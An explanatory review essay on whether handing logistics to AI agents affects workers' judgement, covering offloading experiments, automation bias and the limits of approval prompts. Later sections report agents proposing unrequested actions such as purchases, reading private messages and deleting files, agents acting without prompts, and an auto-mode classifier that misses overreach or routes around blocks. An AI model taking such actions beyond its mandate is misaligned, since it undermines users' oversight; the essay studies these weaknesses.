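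Dillon and colleagues suspect that email changed most because people can handle it differently without asking anyone. Changing meetings requires agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. An agent that arranges meeting times across people's calendars might therefore save time that Copilot in 2024 could not, though it wouldn't necessarily shorten the meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* found statistically significant falls in meeting time at some firms and rises at just as many, although chance would produce some of each. Dillon and colleagues suggest that when AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more of their work into them.

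### Saving one list to learn another

If people do spend the time on something important, they may also do it better because they have less to keep in mind. Laboratory evidence supports a simple version of this idea. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a manuscript published in 2015, Stone and Storm asked 20 students to study a list of ten words in a computer file. The students then either saved the file, knowing they could study it again before being tested on it, or closed it without saving. Next they studied a second list, counted backwards for 20 seconds and tried to recall the second list. They remembered 43 per cent of it after saving the first list and 33 per cent after not saving it.

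Two further experiments showed when the benefit disappears. In one, half of the 48 students got an error message every time they tried to reopen a saved file, and saving did not improve their memory of the next list. In the other, saving helped when the first list had eight words but not when it had two. Stone and Storm think that saving lets people stop keeping the first list in mind, which helps only if they trust the file to be there and the list took effort to remember.

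Other researchers have mostly replicated the effect, within limits. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018), 50 students either put printed lists in a folder or fed them into a shredder. They remembered 3.9 words of the next list after saving and 3.3 after shredding, a smaller effect than in the original experiments. In two online experiments, Tsai et al. (2023), in *An investigation of the saving‐enhanced memory effect*, found it only when people saved the first list and were tested on the second list before the first, an order that tasks at work may not follow.

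The benefit may also extend beyond memory. *Electrophysiological correlates* describes a 2019 study by Runge and colleagues in which people did better at unrelated arithmetic after saving a list. But the gain may be brief. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) cites later work that found it on the first five problems but not across all 15.

Fabrizio and colleagues' own seven experiments, with 892 students, are less encouraging. In one, students who took screenshots of 16 artworks later recognised 56 per cent of them, compared with 74 per cent for students who only looked. The screenshot group was no better than the other at recognising the next 16. In another experiment, taking screenshots didn't improve arithmetic. Recall improved slightly in one experiment, but only under lenient scoring. These experiments were not replications of Stone and Storm's, and in most of them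 nobody told the students to remember the pictures.

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) concludes that the mental resources people free by offloading help them form memories only when they intend to learn something. Otherwise the resources are "lost". Similarly, a manager whose AI agent clears her Thursday afternoon may gain little unless she has already decided how to use the time.

Office workers also tend to do several things at once, and Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) tested whether offloading helps with that. In *Mutual interplay between cognitive offloading and secondary task performance*, 172 people copied patterns of coloured squares from one window into another. Half could look back at the original immediately, while the others had to wait two seconds each time and so memorised more of it. Half of each group also listened to a series of letters and pressed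 a pedal whenever a letter matched the one two before it. People who could look back freely spotted the matches more accurately and found the work less demanding. The improvement remained when the researchers left out responses made during the two-second waits, so the distraction of waiting doesn't seem to explain it. However, the people who looked back most often were not the ones who did best on the letters.

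These experiments make it plausible that handing over a detail frees some mental capacity for a few minutes. They don't show that it improves judgement, because remembering one more word or noticing a repeated letter is much simpler than deciding which of two clients to disappoint.

The unreliable file in Stone and Storm's experiment is the most instructive comparison for someone using an agent. If the result carries over, a manager who doubts her agent will keep remembering her appointments herself, so delegating them will free little of her attention. Trusting the agent completely would free the most, but she would then be least likely to catch its mistakes. The file failed obviously and constantly, so people learned not to rely on it. People whose agent makes only rare, silent errors would not learn to distrust it.

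### The cost of supervising

Participants in the copying experiment didn't have to check whether the original pattern was correct, but an agent's user has to check its work at least some of the time. In the plan-then-execute experiment, people who supervised the agent reported more effort. The same thing may be happening in workplaces. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), an article in Harvard Business Review. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* describes "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions, according to Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*.

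Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of people who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", a form of mental fatigue. Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI. According to the summary in CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use*, work that needed a lot of oversight took up to 14 per cent more mental effort and was associated with 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. People with brain fry also reported 33 per cent more decision fatigue, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026). If supervising agents causes decision fatigue, delegation could make people worse at the decisions it was meant to give them time for.

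The BCG survey can't show that using AI causes fatigue. People who are already overloaded may take on more AI tools to cope, and someone who is exhausted is likely to give gloomy answers to several questions. The fatigue question asked whether people had *ever* experienced it, so a single bad afternoon would count. It also relied on them to tell fatigue caused by AI from fatigue caused by the deadline that made them use it. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. Julie Bedard, one of the authors, told Axios that the team did the research partly because it had seen this fatigue in people regarded as high performers. The team may have been right about those people, but it already believed in the problem before it ran the survey.

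It is also unclear how much of this applies to logistics. The workers most at risk were using several tools or overseeing several agents, which is more tiring than checking a rescheduled meeting. About 9 per cent of managers and leaders reported brain fry, compared with 26 per cent of people in marketing. People who used AI for routine tasks reported less burnout, as supporters of delegation would expect, but not less mental fatigue, which affects difficult decisions more directly.

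The timing of checks may matter as much as their number. Suppose an agent arranges 20 meetings a week for a manager. Arranging each one herself would take her six minutes, and checking the agent's work takes one. If she checks all the meetings together, she saves 100 minutes a week. If each request for approval interrupts her and she needs another five minutes to get back to what she was doing, the checks and interruptions take 120 minutes and she saves nothing.

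### A trial that would answer the question

None of these studies randomly assigned people a scheduling or email agent and then measured the quality of their other decisions. The Copilot experiment came closest, and its size shows that such a trial is feasible.

The trial should assign whole teams, because an agent that moves one person's meetings also changes their colleagues' schedules. Half of the teams would get the agent and half would not. In each group, half of the teams would get two protected hours a week for a decision that each person names on Monday. This would help separate the effect of the agent from the effect of having time set aside for a purpose.

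Every month for six months, participants would do two exercises during an ordinary working week. In the first, they would choose between two written proposals, one with a planted flaw, such as a launch date that depends on a supplier who is already late. Markers who didn't know which group a participant was in would score the choice and the reasons for it. In the second, participants would estimate the probability that real projects will meet their deadlines. The researchers could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the project was on time and 0 if it was late. Lower scores are better. A manager who gave a late project an 80 per cent chance of being on time would score 0.64, while one who gave it 60 per cent would score 0.36. An independent auditor would also count the agent's errors, so that the researchers would notice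 if proposals improved while more meetings were missed.

The effect might be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 58th percentile, a trial that assigned individuals would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people per group

Assigning whole teams rather than individuals takes more people, because teammates tend to resemble each other. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' scores, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, to about 530 with the agent and 530 without. The experiment could also test the effect of the protected hours with the same 1,060 people. Testing whether the agent makes those hours more valuable would take about four times as many, or 4,200, which is still fewer than took part in the Copilot experiment.

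If the protected hours improved decisions and the agent on its own did not, people would probably be using the time it saves for other things, or for supervising it. A firm could then get much of the benefit by clearing two hours in everyone's calendar, with or without an agent.

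## Do people lose the ability, or the confidence, to plan for themselves?

A trial like that would measure people's decisions while they still had the agent, not how well they would manage without it. Suppose a manager has left her calendar to an agent for six months. When the agent goes down, she has to arrange a week by hand and does it badly. She may have lost some of her planning skill, or she may be as skilled as ever but less willing to put up with the tedium, and so settle for the first arrangement that works. If she had lost confidence, she might instead pass the job to a colleague without trying.

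A researcher would have to vary the circumstances to tell whether a manager who plans worse has lost skill, lost confidence, is making less effort or lacks information. If she plans as well as ever when a lot depends on it, she had only been making less effort. If she does well whenever someone insists that she try, she had lacked confidence. If she tries hard and still plans worse than she used to, she may have lost skill, or she may only lack information, because an agent's user can easily stop knowing that the finance director is away on Fridays. The students who took screenshots of artworks also lacked information, since nobody showed that they had become worse at remembering in general.

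### Setting reminders

The research closest to everyday logistics is about reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on "intention offloading", which means using an external cue, such as a phone alert, to remember to do something later.

Many of the experiments use a computer task that Gilbert devised. Participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom edge of a box in order, after getting an instruction such as "drag number 3 to the top instead". They can keep this in their heads, or they can immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge, so that its position reminds them when they get to it. People set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember than when they had one, and when arithmetic questions kept interrupting them. Their unaided memory was also worse in those conditions, so they were using reminders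 where reminders helped.

The delay in this task is only a few seconds, much shorter than the usual gap between agreeing to call a client and calling her. But people's scores weakly predicted whether they remembered to visit a web page for a small bonus two, five and seven days later, and did so better than the older laboratory tests.

A later version of the task shows whether people use reminders too much. In it, people remember about 55 per cent of the instructions unaided and about 95 per cent with reminders. They earn 10 points for each instruction they carry out from memory, or a smaller number, x, for each one they carry out with a reminder. Reminders pay when

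x × 0.95 > 10 × 0.55

which means when x is above about 5.8. Someone who accepts reminders at 5 points earns 4.75 points per instruction on average, when she could have earned 5.5 from memory. Across several experiments, people chose reminders more often than was worthwhile, and the people with the strongest bias in one session tended to have it again later.

People set too many reminders partly because they expected to remember less than they did. In one experiment, Gilbert and colleagues gave some people encouraging feedback and others discouraging feedback on the same practice performance. Encouragement made people more confident and less inclined to use reminders, though their memory was no better. People also seem to want to avoid the effort of remembering. Even participants who had become overconfident set too many reminders, and paying people for good performance reduced the excess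 without removing it. The remaining cause was habit. People who had to use reminders in the first half of an experiment tended to keep using them once they could choose, and people who had to rely on memory tended to keep relying on it.

Scarampi and Gilbert found that people's unaided memory was no worse after a spell with reminders. These experiments show no sign of lost skill, but they do show people handing over a task they could have done, because they doubted themselves or wanted to save effort. Gilbert and colleagues think that fears about such tools are overstated, because people predict long-term harm from short-term evidence. That is fair, but the reassuring result also comes from a single session, which can't show the effects of a year of reminders. They have better evidence that refusing help does harm. Participants forgot about 45 per cent of their intentions without reminders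 and 5 per cent with them, and a manager who gave up calendar alerts to preserve her memory would miss many calls.

The force of habit is the more troubling result for people who use agents. Someone who always takes the reminder never finds out that she would have remembered, so her low opinion of her memory goes uncorrected. A little practice may be enough to correct it. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reports that five practice trials helped people choose better between memory and reminders.

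A user who sets a reminder still forms the intention, decides that it deserves a reminder and chooses when the alert should go off. An agent that orders her task list does some of this for her, and the circles task can't show what happens to people who no longer make those choices.

### Following directions

Drivers who use satellite navigation let it plan the whole route, and many have done so for years. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. Drivers with more GPS experience did worse on tests of how well they noticed landmarks and built a mental map of a place.

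Other researchers have found much the same, and *How is GPS used?* describes the dispute about the cause. People who depend on GPS may get too little practice at finding their own way, or people who get lost easily may use GPS more. The second explanation has some support, because people who depend on GPS also tend to report a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about finding their way.

To find out which came first, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more since then had declined more. Feeling that they had a poor sense of direction also wasn't why the heavier users had taken it up, which counts against the rival explanation as far as people's own accounts can be trusted. But 13 people is very few, as Dahmani and Bohbot acknowledge. In a group of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so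 a significant result is likely to overstate the relationship. Something else could also have caused both changes. For example, a driver who takes a job in an unfamiliar city may start to use GPS more and also get too tired to explore.

If the decline is real, it is the closest thing in this research to a lost skill, because nobody had GPS during the test. But spatial memory is a specialised ability, so its decline is little evidence of whether people get worse at setting priorities. A better comparison may be with a driver who follows spoken directions to an office for a year without learning the streets around it. A manager whose agent books all her meetings could likewise fail to learn which colleagues are overloaded at the end of the month, or whose approval always takes a week. She would need that knowledge to plan well on her own, and a new employee might never acquire it.

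### What workers report about their own thinking

Much of the research on AI at work relies on self-reports. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that such answers can't establish that AI caused anyone to think less. People may also think less about a task because the AI is good at it and little depends on the result, which is often sensible. The survey is therefore evidence that workers believe they put in less effort while using AI, but it didn't test what they could do without it.

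A larger study seemed to concern planning directly. Sarah Baldeo, who runs the consultancy ID Quotient, published a paper in April 2026 about 1,923 adults who had used generative AI for ten simulated work tasks, some of which involved planning and sequencing. In its best-known result, 58 per cent said the AI had done most of the thinking. Participants who challenged or changed the AI's suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning, according to a press release from ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026).

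None of these figures can count as evidence now. The journal has retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share her data with the editors, as Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reported in September. Sandra Grinschgl, who also led the experiment where people copied patterns of coloured squares, was the first to doubt the paper publicly. She and two colleagues thought some results were mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. The bars on one chart didn't match their labels, and the paper's title mentioned executive function, the mental control that planning depends on, although Baldeo had not measured it.

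Baldeo blamed a rendering error for the chart. In *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026), ID Quotient Advisory Group said that participants' consent and Canadian ethics rules prevented it from sharing their records, and it announced a revised manuscript that makes no causal claim. Privacy can be a good reason to withhold records, but it leaves nobody else able to check the numbers. Even sound data would not have settled the cause, since people who are already confident may be more willing to reject an AI's suggestions.

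A smaller experiment gives better evidence about confidence. In *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, 269 people did writing tasks from their own occupations. Some wrote without AI, some copied its output, and some worked with it actively. The researchers then asked how confident they felt about doing such work without AI. Copying can make people doubt their skills, according to a summary from Penn State, where one of the researchers works.

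A short session of copying can't have made anyone a much worse writer, so confidence can evidently fall while skill stays the same. In the reminder experiments, people with less confidence delegated more. Together, the two results suggest a loop in which delegating lowers people's confidence, which leads them to delegate more. Nobody seems to have tracked this loop in the same people over time. Copying a report is also more likely to make someone feel superfluous than having a meeting moved for her, since many people have never taken much pride in scheduling.

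### Accepting an answer without working it out

Tests of performance avoid the problem of self-report. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes.

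Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant that was set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both their intuition and their deliberate reasoning.

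The 15-point drop shows lower effort. Some people who would have solved a puzzle alone didn't solve it when the assistant's wrong answer was available, but nothing suggests that they had lost the ability. Under Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" standard, a person who has found the assistant reliable may reasonably follow it on a puzzle that has no consequences for her. Shaw told PsyPost that surrender isn't always a bad thing, and that controlled puzzles are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

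People also have to judge whether they know enough to answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With that advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or were shown it automatically.

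Planners often need to suspend judgement. A manager who doesn't yet know when a supplier will deliver should probably leave the launch date open. If her AI agent puts a date in the calendar, she may stop noticing that she had no basis for choosing one. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people rely on the AI less and decline to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. So participants could hold back, and part of the problem was that they had little reason to. Every piece of AI advice in the experiments was wrong by design, so the results show how people behave when AI fails, but not how often they would be better off ignoring it.

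These results are compatible with the writing experiment, although confidence rose in one case and fell in the other, because the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues asked how sure people were of an answer they had reached with AI's help, while the writers rated how well they thought they could work without it. A manager can be confident in the week her agent has planned but doubt that she could have planned it herself.

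### When the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied something closer to the manager's situation in July by taking the AI away. They ran three randomised experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Half of the participants had an assistant in a sidebar, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already given the solution to each problem. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did the same three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

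In each pair below, the first figure is for people who had used the assistant and the second is for people who never had it. The last column is the remainder after the other two columns.

| Unaided test | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

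The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. This excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

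Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in every experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). Most of it looks like lower effort, although some people will have skipped problems they couldn't do. Liu and colleagues suggest that once an assistant has finished tasks in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of, which would be a failure of confidence.

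Part of the gap in wrong answers is probably skill that the comparison group had gained, rather than skill that people with the assistant had lost. The comparison group had just worked through a dozen problems by themselves and seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake, while many people with the assistant had copied its answers. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent of those who asked for hints or explanations and 89 per cent of those who didn't use the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so a lack of interest in fractions could explain both the copying and the low scores.

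All this happened within about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone whether it builds up over months. Participants could also press "skip" without losing pay. A manager whose agent is down can't skip the meeting with the auditors, so she will probably persist for longer than they did. She might still settle for the first hour that suits three of the five people, when a month earlier she would have kept looking for one that suited everybody.

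The best-known evidence on whether people lose a skill they already use in their jobs comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

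Liu and colleagues class this study as correlational, and its design leaves other explanations open. No group of centres carried on without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time, including the mix of patients, could be responsible. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 in the later period, counting those done with and without AI, and tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths whether or not they had used AI. Only 19 doctors examined the patients, so a few performing worse that winter could have lowered the average.

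Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to a system that marks suspicious spots may search the screen less actively when the system is off, but still recognise a growth as well as ever. Researchers could test this by showing the same doctors still images and asking them to look for growths. If they did as well as before, the problem would be attention rather than skill. The difference matters mainly to anyone designing a remedy, because a reminder to look carefully might restore attention but wouldn't bring back a skill.

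Finding a growth is more like spotting an unflagged error in a calendar than like planning. The study therefore gives some reason to fear that a manager would miss a scheduling clash after months of having an agent flag them, but it is weak evidence that she would forget how to plan a week.

### Does handing over logistics lead to handing over judgement?

None of these researchers tested whether delegating logistics makes people more likely to defer to AI on matters of judgement. To do so, they would have to give some people an agent for logistics and others none, then offer both groups AI advice on something that takes judgement, such as which of two clients to disappoint, and see whether the people with the agent accepted more bad advice. In the experiments above, the researchers measured how people did on the task they had delegated or one very like it. Liu and colleagues found a similar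 pattern with fractions and with reading, but each group did badly on the kind of problem it had used AI for.

The reminder experiments are weak evidence that delegating routine choices and delegating larger decisions may be connected. People kept to a strategy after they no longer had to, but they were still doing the same task, dragging circles around a box. Someone who gets used to letting an agent choose meeting times may well keep doing so. Letting it decide who needs to attend is a bigger step, and she might never take it if she thinks of the two as different kinds of work.

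In a week with no shared free hour, she is more likely to take it without noticing. Even then, she hasn't extended her habits from logistics to judgement, because she has only given her usual instruction.

A recent theory suggests that managers may think more for themselves when they know they will have to justify a decision. Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and three colleagues published *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* online in the Academy of Management Review in August 2026. Phronesis is practical wisdom, the feel for people and circumstances that managers develop through experience. The university's announcement describes two paths. In the first, managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to form knowledge of their own. In the second, managers who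 expect to justify their decision use the AI's answer to test their reasoning. Because an AI system often can't explain its answer well, they have to work out the missing reasons themselves.

Nordqvist notes that this model is theoretical and that nobody has yet tested it on managers. It also seems to assume that a manager will notice gaps in the AI's explanations, but a fluent explanation might satisfy both her and her boss.

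Some experimental results fit the model. Marcoccia and colleagues found that penalties for wrong answers made people more careful, and having to defend a decision is a kind of penalty. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 1,200 managers, who found 18 per cent fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The managers also assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI. Feeling responsible and checking well seem to go together here, but the researchers changed the AI's label and measured both, so they didn't show that feeling responsible made people check. It is also a consultancy's own study.

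People who share a calendar already have to explain changes to some colleagues more than to others. If a manager's agent moves her weekly meeting with a trainee for the third time, the trainee is unlikely to demand a reason, while the finance director would quickly ask for one. The manager will therefore think hardest about appointments with people who can make her explain herself. Even if the trainee does ask, the manager can have the agent draft the reply, and the trainee will get a polite message with a plausible reason that the manager never had.

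## Do approval prompts, warnings and forced pauses keep people thinking?

A manager may think harder when a colleague is likely to ask for her reasons. Software can also make her stop and think, even if no one will ask. The usual method is an approval prompt, where the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. In principle, a person then sees every mistake and can stop it before it takes effect.

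### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

Neither figure proves that anyone was careless. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposed actions are fine. A careful user who refuses only the five bad ones approves 95 per cent, but so does someone who refuses five at random and, on average, stops only one bad action in 20. A user who does her job well, stopping all five bad actions but wrongly refusing two good ones, approves 93 per cent.

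Researchers can judge how well people check actions only if they know what share of the bad ones people stop. Anthropic measured this in a test with planted commands, and the testers blocked only 13.6 per cent of them overall. That is much better evidence of inattention than any approval rate.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A rejection doesn't always mean that the user caught an error, because she may have changed her mind.

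Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A calendar agent's prompt is uninformative in the same way if it shows that "Budget" would move to Wednesday at two but not that the board needs the figures on Tuesday.

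Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that someone who has approved a hundred similar actions wants the agent to act without approval.

### Seeing the same prompt again

People lose some of their attention to a prompt before they have thought about it. Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones. The scans alone don't show that people ignored the warnings, because a familiar image may take less effort to process.

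Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, also measured what people did, in a field experiment. People heeded permission warnings substantially less often as three weeks went by. Those who received "polymorphic" warnings, which kept changing in appearance, also became less careful, but much more slowly, and they still heeded most warnings at the end. The BYU Marriott School of Business, at the researchers' university, says in *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) that slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 per cent more of the time.

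An agent could vary its prompts in the same way, and three weeks is long enough to suggest that the benefit isn't just novelty. But a new colour or layout only gets a manager to look at the prompt, and doesn't show her that the meeting has moved past its deadline. It would also draw her attention to the 95 prompts in 100 that don't need it. Someone who heeds an unnecessary security warning usually loses little, whereas a manager who refuses a good booking has to find another.

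### Approving a day of errands

An August 2026 experiment comes much closer to office logistics. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

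One group had to approve every action. In another, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and prompted people about ten, including all seven that nobody had requested. People in the last group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones, and those asked about ten actions blocked 53.9 per cent. People with their own rules blocked 97 of 245, or 39.6 per cent. The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when prompted about it.

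| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Asked about ten actions | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
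| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The people who had to approve every action used some judgement. They approved about 73 per cent of all prompts, a much lower share than Claude Code's users do, and were much more willing to let the agent phone the airport than post in public. They spent about eight seconds on each action. Some of their approvals were probably sensible. Yan classed an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a traveller might be glad that the agent had confirmed her flight, though it is harder to see why a user would want it to delete a timesheet permanently.

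The rules gave little protection because people rarely used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The calendar rule suggested earlier has the same weakness. It ends by telling the agent to ask, so it protects the trainee's meeting only if the manager reads the question and is prepared to say no.

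It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting limits made them feel that any action they were still asked about must be acceptable. Yan kept adding people to this group after random assignment had stopped, so its members may have been more permissive from the start. The gap between them and the people who were asked about ten actions was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

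### Asking only about risky actions

If too many prompts dull people's attention, an agent could ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising agents that has a rule of this kind. The agent needs approval to send an email, submit a form or make a purchase, but not to enter an ordinary search.

The share of bad actions that such a system stops is

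r × d

where r is the share of bad actions it asks about and d is the share of those that the user refuses. Asking about everything makes r equal to 1 but may lower d. If a selective system asks about 80 per cent of bad actions and its users refuse 60 per cent of those, it stops 48 per cent. Asking about everything is then better only if people would still refuse more than 48 per cent of the bad actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent.

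Fewer prompts did not seem to raise d in Yan's experiment. People who were asked about ten actions blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested ones than people who were asked about all 18. However, 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to wear anyone down.

The harder problem is r, because the system has to recognise which actions are risky. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model for this. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step then reasons about whatever was flagged. Anthropic tested it on 52 real agent actions that went further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A calendar agent could make the same mistake if a manager told it to "clear my Friday" and it treated that as consent to cancel a meeting with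 the auditors that the manager meant to keep.

The model did much better on the commands that Anthropic planted for its testers, blocking 89 per cent of them, but those commands were clearly dangerous. When auto mode blocks an action, it often finds another route without asking users, which may make them safer but gives them less reason to think.

*SEAM* (November 2026) paused agents on the final review page of a task and asked them whether to submit or stop. When that page showed the fact that made the action harmful, the agents answered "stop" in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks. When they had read the fact several steps earlier, in the email that made the request, they answered "stop" in only 2 to 14 per cent, and the question made almost no difference. This is a serious weakness for logistics, because the reason a meeting can't move past Tuesday is more likely to be in an email than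 on the calendar page.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also lets an agent put one person's interests ahead of another's without asking. For example, it could move a trainee's weekly talk five weeks in a row, because each move is easy to undo and does little harm.

Users may not even know which actions will produce a prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by its permissions, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, used Gmail without asking. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who expects a prompt for everything may assume from the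 lack of one that the agent has done nothing, which is a form of automation bias. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Users can click "allow" without thinking. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this by making users wait or do some of the work first.

The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people had no AI. In the two ordinary designs, people immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and one version also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The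 three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** the person had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- **Update:** the person decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table gives the averages for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
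| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

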